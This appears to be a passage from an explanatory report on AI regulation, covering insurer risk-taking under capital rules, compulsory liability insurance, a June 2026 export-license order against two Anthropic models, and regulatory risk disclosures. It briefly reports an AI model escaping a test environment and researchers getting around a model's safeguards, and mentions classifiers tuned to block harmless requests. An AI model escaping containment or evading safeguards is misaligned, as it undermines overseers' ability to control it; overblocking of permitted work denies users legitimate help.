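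Besides changing their investments, insurers can take risks by cutting their reserves, the money they set aside for future claims. *Property-Casualty Insurance Guaranty Funds And Insurer Vulnerability To Misfortune* presents evidence that managers did this in response to guaranty fund laws. The evidence was strongest for policies that cover businesses against several hazards at once.

A third option for an insurer in trouble is to sell more policies by pricing them too low, which raises cash quickly because customers pay now and claim later. Bohn and Hall (1997), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, found that more than a third of failed property and casualty insurers had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before they failed. The growth was greatest in types of insurance where claims take years to arrive. Some of these insurers may have failed because they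 grew too fast, without meaning to gamble. But Bohn and Hall point out that guaranty funds let an insurer borrow from its customers with little discipline from investors. They also found less of this behavior where regulators had more resources, which fits the evidence on bank examiners.

Economists have tested whether banks with more valuable licenses take less risk, but they have rarely tested this for insurers. They have better evidence on how insurers respond to a flawed measure of risk.

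### The riskiest bonds in each category

Regulators sort an insurer's corporate bonds into six categories by credit rating and require more capital for riskier categories. In the 2000s, an insurer needed $0.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated A or better, $0.96 for bonds rated BBB, and $16.96 for bonds rated CCC. But rating agencies are slow to update ratings, and bonds in the same category can differ a good deal in risk.

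Suppose two bonds are both in the safest category, but one pays 4% a year and the other pays 5% because investors think it more likely to default. An insurer that moves $10 billion from the first to the second reports $100 million more income a year and needs no extra capital.

Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, tested whether insurers do this by comparing their quarterly holdings from 2004 to 2010 with those of mutual funds and pension funds, which do not face these capital rules. Insurers preferred the safer categories, as regulators intended, but within a category they preferred the riskier bonds. A 2012 draft by Becker and Ivashina looked at bonds rated BBB or better that any of these three kinds of investor held before the financial crisis. Insurers held 63% of the lowest-yielding quarter of these bonds and 86% of the highest-yielding quarter.

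The extra yield reflected real risk. Within the safest category, bonds that cost the most to insure against default had a 6% chance of falling to a lower category in the next quarter, against 1% for those that cost the least. The bonds insurers favored were more volatile and earned no more in the end, so insurers weren't simply better at picking bonds. During the crisis, the insurers that had favored such bonds most lost the most equity value, according to CFA Institute's *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market Digest Summary* (2016).

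The habit was stronger among insurers with little capital to spare. This fits the idea that firms with less to lose take more risk, but these insurers also gain most from investments that need little capital, which could also explain the result. Becker and Ivashina also found the habit stronger in companies with poor corporate governance, though they had data on relatively few firms.

The practice disappeared during the crisis, in the second half of 2007, but was back two years later. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) found that insurers then increased their holdings of securities made from bundles of corporate loans almost ninefold in a decade, to $125 billion in 2019. They preferred the middle-ranking slices, which pay more than the safest. The paper attributes this preference to capital rules that don't distinguish finely enough between levels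 of risk.

Life insurers also found a way to make their obligations look smaller. In a 2016 paper, Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo studied what they called shadow insurance, in which a licensed insurer passes obligations to another company in the same group that faces looser rules. Obligations passed on this way grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. The insurers that did this had about half the market, and by 2012 they were passing on 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from 2 cents. In a working version of the paper, Koijen and Yogo estimated that counting these obligations properly would multiply the insurers' chance of default by 3.5. Customers probably gained something too, because the practice made policies cheaper to supply.

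Capital rules reduced the risks they measured by steering insurers toward safer categories, but insurers took more of the risks the rules didn't measure. An AI regulator that categorized models by test score should expect something similar. For example, two models might get the same score on a test of biological knowledge, while one runs with far less human supervision. If supervision doesn't affect the category, a developer saves money by supervising less. The developer might also move its riskiest experiments to an affiliate, so a license should cover the whole corporate group.

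### How compulsory insurance could make a developer careful

Before covering an AI developer, an insurer has to estimate the chance and cost of an accident and set the premium to match. It can refuse cover unless the developer takes certain precautions, then check that the developer keeps them up. The insurer keeps the premium whether or not there is an accident, so it gains by preventing accidents.

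But insurance also creates moral hazard. Which effect is larger depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is, and on what the company would have lost without insurance.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of an accident starts at 10% and each extra billion dollars spent on care cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. This time, the accident would cause $20 billion of harm, the developer is liable for all of it, and its insurance policy covers the full amount.

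| Chance of an accident | No insurance | Premium depends on care | Same premium whatever the care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $5 billion | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Developer with $50 billion | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Without insurance, the small developer spends nothing on care. It can lose only $5 billion, so the first dollar of care would save it just 50 cents. If its premium depends on care, it spends about $0.7 billion on care to lower the premium from $2 billion to $1 billion. The large developer would spend that much even without insurance, because it can pay for the whole accident. An accurate premium therefore doesn't change how much care it takes, but a flat premium makes it careless because taking care no longer saves it money.

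There is some evidence for this from the oil industry. In a 2019 paper, Judson Boomhower studied an insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers in Texas to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers did much less environmental damage afterward and also produced less, while the large companies that produced most of the oil were unaffected. If AI is similar, compulsory insurance will most affect developers that can't pay for their accidents.

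Besides adjusting the price, insurers can monitor customers and require precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored. Cyber insurers now often require customers to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

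The cyber market also shows that insurers can do well without knowing much about each customer. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet losses across the market that year came to only 32% of premiums. An insurer that sets premiums by a company's size and industry can be roughly right on average while giving no customer a reason to be more careful. Similar premiums would still discourage AI developers from growing too fast if the price rose with the amount of computing a developer used.

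An insurer also cares about what it has to pay, which can differ from the harm done. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, in case they became evidence of negligence. That may have saved money in court, but it left the company less able to prevent the next attack. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to do little to make AI developers safer. Trout is more hopeful but accepts the point about lawyers, and recommends disclosure rules and strict liability, under which an insurer gains much less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

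### Nuclear power

The best precedent for compulsory insurance is American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an operator must insure against harm to the public to hold its license. The policy pays no matter who was at fault, and after a serious accident victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. No single insurer would take on the risk, so a group of them formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

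The pool covers roughly $500 million of harm at each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for the rest, which could be a very large amount. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost the equivalent of almost $190 billion, including dismantling the reactors.

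The pool employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants regularly, and it adjusts premiums based on what they find. Its members also judged the danger better than the government did. In the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. For a hundred reactors, the insurers' rate meant an incident every four years, compared with every two hundred at the government's rate. Trout notes that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

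Even so, the pool was already insuring the plant at Three Mile Island when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979. Operators had also been liable for a share of each other's accidents since 1975, but they owed nothing until an accident happened, and they did little to supervise each other. That changed after 1979, when the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. Operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly covers the operators' own losses. An operator has to belong to INPO to buy insurance from the mutual, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

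INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it has occasionally gone further. When the managers of one utility ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. According to Trout, serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%.

It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from insurance. Government regulation became stricter at the same time, and operators had just seen that one company's accident could ruin business for all of them. Officials could also revoke an operator's license, which gave operators a strong reason to heed INPO's warnings.

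In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes similar rules for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to insure against that liability, up to a cap. The cap keeps premiums affordable, and Trout argues it does little to encourage carelessness if it is well above what a developer could pay anyway.

This is harder with AI developers than with nuclear operators. More than ninety American reactors can share the cost of an accident, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. To provide $16 billion, five developers would each have to pay $3.2 billion. A reactor also keeps the same basic design for decades, so inspectors get to know it, whereas an AI insurer would have to reassess the risk with every new model.

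The biggest difference is competition. In 1979 most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share what they knew and criticize each other with little risk to themselves. AI developers would be letting their competitors inspect their work.

### A requirement for frontier AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), also by Trout, examines whether insurers would make frontier AI safer. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research. Trout first looks for reasons developers take too little care, then asks whether insurers could address them.

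Apart from the race for market share, it finds three main reasons. Safety research is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to rivals. One developer's disaster would damage every developer's reputation, so each is tempted to rely on the others' caution. Startup founders also tend to be overconfident, especially about disasters that have never happened. An insurer that covered several developers would benefit from safety research whichever developer used it, and would have to consider rare disasters because it would pay for them.

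Trout expects little from a law requiring many companies to carry modest insurance, say $100 million, against all sorts of AI accidents. Insurers would compete on price and wait to see what claims came in. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would buy their policies from captives, insurance companies they own, so no outsider would have a reason to check on them.

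The paper recommends requiring only the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion each in insurance against specific catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Cover from a developer's own insurance subsidiary (a captive) would not count, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer so much cover, the developers would have to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to, the government could force insurers to create a pool, and it could threaten this from the start.

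The insurers Trout spoke to suggested premiums of 6% to 10% a year for much smaller policies. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. A discount on that premium would make better security worthwhile if the security was cheap enough, but the discount would do little to slow the race. In the earlier example of scarce licenses, finishing a month sooner was worth $1.8 billion to a developer, nine times the annual premium.

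Most of the insurer's power would therefore come from refusing cover. If a license required insurance, a developer that lost its policy would have to stop, even if no official ordered it to. The insurer might be more willing than an official to act on a bad inspection, because keeping the customer could cost it $2 billion. But if hospitals and the armed forces depended on the developer, the government might well suspend the insurance requirement.

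The members of a mutual would be deciding whether their rivals could stay in business, and they might refuse cover to a newcomer for reasons unrelated to safety. Trout points out that American antitrust law does not protect insurers that organize a boycott, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It would still be hard to prove that a high premium was unfair when nobody knows the true risk. The members could also agree to be lenient with one another.

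Still, the studies of guaranty funds give some support to Trout's preference for a mutual, since mutual insurers were less inclined than stock insurers to gamble. If capital rules put all AI policies in one category, a stock insurer would have a strong incentive to sell the riskiest ones, which bring in the highest premiums. American International Group (AIG) did something similar before 2008, when one of its subsidiaries sold protection on mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to cover widespread failures. The US government had to rescue AIG.

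Negligence law could also weaken an insurer's interest in safety. Courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry. A single insurer that covered every developer might therefore resist improvements, because if one developer adopted a better method, the others could look careless in court. Strict liability would remove this incentive.

Insurance also works poorly for harms that take decades to appear or that nobody can trace to a particular developer, because victims may never bring claims. It does little about harms caused by criminals, because the risk depends only partly on the developer's precautions and insurers have struggled to predict how attackers will change their methods.

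### Losses too large to insure

Trout estimates that a company can get at most about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several of the largest commercial policies. American property and casualty insurers together own about $1.1 trillion more than they expect to owe, and this surplus has to back every home, car and factory they insure. A trillion-dollar AI disaster would use up nearly all of it. Insurers have withdrawn from a market after much smaller losses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it until the government agreed to share the risk.

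Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its share prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. The warning is not a forecast, since a prospectus has to list almost everything that could go wrong. But the size of the industry's surplus makes the warning quite believable, and Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic already could not buy enough insurance for the ordinary lawsuits they faced.

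A law that required full insurance against the worst disasters would therefore be a ban, because nobody could sell the policy. A requirement that insurers could meet would leave most of the loss uninsured. Suppose the developer with $50 billion to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster had to add $20 billion of insurance, at a premium that accurately reflected its care. The chance of a disaster would fall from 2% to about 1.4%, still far above the ideal 0.1%. Insurers might lower it further by requiring precautions, but only if they knew which ones work.

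The government would probably pay for part of what remained. It could rescue the developer directly, help victims, send emergency teams, or award the company generous contracts to keep it going. Trout calls the effect on developers "charity hazard". If a developer expected the government to absorb half of its loss, it would cut its spending on care as much as if official approval spared it half the blame, and the chance of a disaster would double to 4%.

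Developers can't be sure that the government would rescue them. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, the companies responsible seem to have received little help they did not repay. An AI disaster might turn the public against the industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, and then politicians would be more likely to punish a developer than to save it. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because other companies would replace any that failed. He was talking about companies that run out of money, and his argument is much weaker if one disaster threatens all of them at once.

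Trout has proposed that the government charge developers in advance for the risk it bears from disasters too large for private insurers. A premium that rose with the danger would discourage reckless projects even if the government never paid a claim, and the money could fund safety research. But governments are not good at setting such prices. The federal terrorism program charges nothing until after an attack, and then charges everyone much the same rate. Federal flood insurance has charged many homeowners too little for the risk, even though officials have over a century of flood records, and the program owes the Treasury more than $20 billion.

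## The license requirement placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. The requirement lasted 18 days. It is the closest the United States has come to licensing frontier AI, although officials imposed it by private letter, on one company, after the models had been released.

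### Eighteen days without the models

In an order of 2 June, President Trump asked developers to volunteer their models for government tests and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026). Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit over the episode.

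Anthropic released the two models a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with many more safeguards than Mythos 5, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on these safeguards, and it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

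At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter's main demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that the company apply for an "individually-validated license" before sending either model abroad or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, carried civil and criminal penalties, and would last until further notice. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

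On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the license requirement for both models, and users began to regain access the next day.

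Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious flaws, and computing power for joint research.

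Both of Lutnick's later letters removed the license requirement for certain users or models. Neither granted a license, so nobody learned how officials would judge an application.

### Two accounts of the reason

Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter didn't explain what had changed since the release three days earlier. The reported cause was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found they could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

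*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute over how serious this finding was. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, called it grave and said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models could do the same things. It later reported that several weaker models had found the same software vulnerabilities in its tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

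Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. After a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said such evaluations were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. But according to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though even strong safeguards may leave too much risk if what the models can do is dangerous enough.

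Developers would draw different lessons from the two accounts. If Sacks is right, Anthropic lost its models because it ignored a warning, and other developers can avoid the same outcome by responding quickly. If Anthropic is right, officials punished it for a kind of weakness that every developer's safeguards have.

Suppose an order like this costs a developer $1 billion in lost sales, and better safeguards cost $100 million. If the safeguards cut the chance of an order from 25% to 5%, they save $200 million on average and are worth buying. But if officials issue orders over any narrow flaw, the safeguards might cut the chance only to 20%. They would then save $50 million on average, which is less than they cost.

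The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it even harder to tell what developers should learn from the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that the order was retaliation for the dispute, but a developer that suspects it was has less reason to expect that more testing would prevent a similar order.

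### Doubts about the legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

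The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground is an awkward fit because the order also shut out Canadians.

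It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the developer's servers. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

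Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds weak one argument the government could make, that access gradually gives the technology away because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers. An expert can similarly work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But the order covered all use of the models, including harmless use.

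No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The doubts would have been little help to a developer deciding whether to comply, since defiance risked prosecution and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 18 days of negotiation.

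### Orders by letter and licenses by published rules

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law, fair and based on technical facts. A well-designed licensing law would differ from the June order in most of the ways that affect a developer's incentives.

| Feature | The June order | Licensing by published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Officials published none | Developers know the standard before they apply |
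| Timing | Three days after release | Before release, or before training |
| Notice | Less than ninety minutes | Fixed deadlines, with time to correct problems |
| Appeal | The letter lifting the order promised no hearing or appeal if Commerce reimposed it | Written reasons and a right to challenge them |
| Equal treatment | One company's two models | Every developer above the threshold |
| Cost of refusal | Existing customers lose a model, with no end date | The developer loses time before customers depend on the model |

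The order also needed less review than approving a license application under it would have. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about many of these points on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked twelve questions, including whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get its models back. Under a licensing law, a developer should be able to find the answer to the last question in the law itself.

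The suspension was probably a fairly mild penalty in itself. If the developer in the earlier examples, with profits of $5 billion a year, had to close completely for 18 days, it would lose about $250 million, an eighth of what it could gain by cutting a corner. Anthropic, by contrast, could still sell its older models. But nobody knew on 12 June how long the order would last, and an indefinite suspension is a much more frightening threat than 18 days of lost sales.

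Some customers may also have left for good. Lawfare argues that the order damaged trust in American AI abroad. It cites Sakana, a Japanese developer that advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American contractor that urged customers to use models they could control themselves. These are sales pitches and don't show how many customers moved. If many did, American developers would have less to lose from a future order, because those customers would already be gone. CEPA points out that the shutdown also hurt defenders, since Mythos 5's users were security teams looking for flaws to fix.

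One advantage of orders by letter is that officials can act within hours on a danger that no rule anticipated. A licensing law would need an emergency power for the same reason, such as the FRONTIER Act's provisional stop order. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for remedies in proportion to them. For example, officials could have given Anthropic a week to correct the flaw and ordered a suspension only if it failed.

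Mayer Brown suggests that instead of sending a letter to one company, Commerce could publish a technical description of the abilities it considers risky, so that all developers know what might require an export license. This would be fairer, but like any capability threshold, it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities in their models.

### What developers did next

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and accepting that loss of usefulness is a form of caution. It is doubtful that this made anyone much safer, because Anthropic says the technique revealed no dangerous abilities that weaker models lacked. If that is right, the company spent part of those weeks on the problem officials had noticed instead of the most serious one, much like Alice's employer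 in the LessWrong story.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and this may prove more useful. The scale would rate a way around a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. If officials adopted such a scale, developers would know better which flaws could lead officials to restrict a model. But Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first measure, so officials have good reason not to let developers write the scale alone.

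OpenAI restricted its next release two weeks after the order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, said that the GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) reports that officials approved access customer by customer. CAISI ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The models went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

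An anonymous source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release a model. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release. OpenAI said it had accepted the restriction as the best way to reach more users soon, but that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. A rival had just lost two models overnight, so OpenAI would have had trouble treating the request as optional. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

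Still, the license requirement may not be what slowed GPT-5.6's release. The president's order had already invited developers to give officials early access, and OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity, so it might have released the model gradually anyway. OpenAI had also spent several weeks testing its safeguards, and some of that work probably began before Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. We can't tell from this one case how much of the companies' caution came from fear of losing a model, because the requirement came ten days after a new policy and applied to a company already in a dispute with the government.

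American and British officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not protect Anthropic from the order. Developers continued to work with officials before releasing models. By September, OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for government review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Closer contact with American officials has partly replaced contact with other testers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, so some of the most experienced testers outside the industry did not check it. The institute did test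 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

There is no public evidence that a developer hid a model or a dangerous ability because of the order. But such evidence would be hard to find, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even reveal that one took place. An export order also applies only when foreign nationals get access, so a team of American citizens could keep using a restricted model in-house while the company negotiated.

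OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model that autumn. According to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, OpenAI concluded that the model did not meet the company's safety requirements. OpenAI had also just paused training after another model escaped a test environment. That incident seems more likely to have made the company cautious than an order against Anthropic three months earlier.

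### Secret thresholds and later uses of the power

The White House finished its voluntary review framework by the start of August but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that open-source developers largely missed that preview. Secret tests are harder to game, but a small developer that knows nothing about the framework can't prepare for it as its largest rivals can.

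Commerce does not appear to have restricted another AI model this way since June. However, it sends these letters privately, so the public learns of one only if somebody discloses it.

Its latest published rule, in effect since 19 November, covers advanced chips and the data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights. AI developers still can't look up what would bring them a letter like Anthropic's, though chip sellers can now look up when they need an export license.

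## How developers and investors treat regulation as a risk

Without published rules, AI developers and their investors have to guess how likely the Commerce Department is to restrict the next model. Regulatory risk is the chance that new rules or official decisions will reduce a firm's value, and it can lead a developer to hurry, wait or take more care.

### What a risk factor can reveal

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, usually in a filing called Form S-1. The prospectus lists risk factors, which are things that could make the shares a bad investment. The company must then update the list each year in its annual report, Form 10-K.

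These lists are long because investors can sue over a prospectus that omits an important fact, but not over a listed disaster that never happens. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly list many risks.

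Companies usually list risk factors without giving probabilities, so two companies could warn of a ban in identical words even if one thought the chance was 1% and the other thought it was 40%. Still, John Campbell and colleagues found in a 2014 paper that American firms facing more risk disclosed more risk factors and gave more space to the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. A warning is more informative if it describes something that has already happened to the company, because courts can find it misleading to present such an event as only a possibility.

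### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that AI laws are changing quickly in many places, which leaves it uncertain about what it can develop, release and sell (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, highlights a warning in the prospectus that competitors in less regulated regions could develop and release products faster if the United States and other Western countries tighten their rules.

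Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warns it may need official authorization before it gives people of certain nationalities access to its technology, even inside the United States. Restrictions like those of June could also return, last longer or cover more models. The company admits that its export compliance has not always worked and that it has itself reported violations to the government. It also cites the White House's framework for reviewing models before release.

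Anthropic's most unusual warning is that its own views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It fears investigations, rules that officials apply to it but not to similar rivals, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), an Italian news report, adds that this could affect which models the company releases, where it operates and which customers it serves.

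Government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the company could easily afford to lose them. Anthropic also warns that official hostility could drive away its commercial customers and partners, which would hurt it far more.

Anthropic's prospectus is an imperfect guide to what its managers believe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi judges that much of the prospectus is boilerplate, and that the company plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. The company may have overstated some risks to avoid lawsuits and understated others to attract investors.

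### What its rivals have disclosed

In its annual report for 2025, Google's parent company Alphabet treats AI law as one item in a long list, between competition law and data privacy. It names the EU's AI Act and the new California and New York laws on frontier developers, and notes that state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year. It says new laws in these fields could make its products less useful, impose substantial costs and limit what it can offer. Alphabet also worries that lesser-known competitors can interpret existing laws aggressively because officials watch them less closely, which is a slightly different complaint from Anthropic's.

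The comparison is not quite fair, because Alphabet filed its report in February, four months before the June order. Alphabet also earns most of its money from advertising, so losing permission to release a model would threaten a smaller part of its business.

In its annual report for the year to June 2023, Microsoft warned of possible liability under AI laws then proposed in the EU. Meta's annual report for 2023 listed closer regulatory scrutiny among the risks of its AI work. These warnings are too general to show whether either company expected to need a license.

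OpenAI filed a prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and had not decided when to sell shares, according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* explains that a confidential filing lets a company prepare for a sale without making its risk disclosures public. OpenAI must publish them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Until then, outsiders can't compare its view of regulation with Anthropic's.

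### How a threat to profits changes the cost of delay

Suppose new rules could end a project's profits at any time, with a chance of *λ* a year. The probability that the profits last for *t* years is then *e*^(−*λt*). Investors already discount a dollar that arrives in *t* years to *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly return they require. Multiplying the two gives

*e*^(−*rt*) × *e*^(−*λt*) = *e*^(−(*r* + *λ*)*t*)

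so the threat works exactly like a higher discount rate, *r* + *λ* instead of *r*. If a developer delays a project by *T* years, it loses a share of the project's value equal to

1 − *e*^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*)

With *r* at 10%, a three-month delay costs 2.5% of the value when there is no threat. With *λ* at 20%, it costs 7.2%.

These percentages can mislead because the threat also lowers the project's value. A model that would earn $10 billion a year for as long as the developer can sell it is worth $10 billion/(*r* + *λ*), which is $100 billion without the threat and $33.3 billion with it. If three months of tests would remove a 5% chance of an accident that would end the business, the tests are worth 5% of the project's value.

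| Threat from new rules | Value if released now | Cost of a three-month delay | Gain from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 20% a year that sales of every model end | $33.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 20% a year that officials bar all unreleased models | $100 billion | $7.2 billion | $5.0 billion |

Without the threat of new rules, the developer runs the tests. If new rules could end all sales, it skips them because the future profits that the tests protect are worth only a third as much, while the delay costs no more in dollars than before. If the rules would spare models already on sale, those profits keep their full value, but the delay costs almost three times as much because the model might never go on sale.

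With these numbers, the developer skips the tests in both cases once *λ* is above about 10%. But few rules would wipe out the entire value of unreleased models. If a new rule reduced that value by a tenth, the same 20% yearly risk would raise the cost of a three-month delay only from 2.5% to 2.9% of the project's value. Developers therefore have a strong reason to hurry when they fear a ban, a refused license or a state takeover, but only a weak one when they expect more paperwork.

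### Evidence that owners hurry

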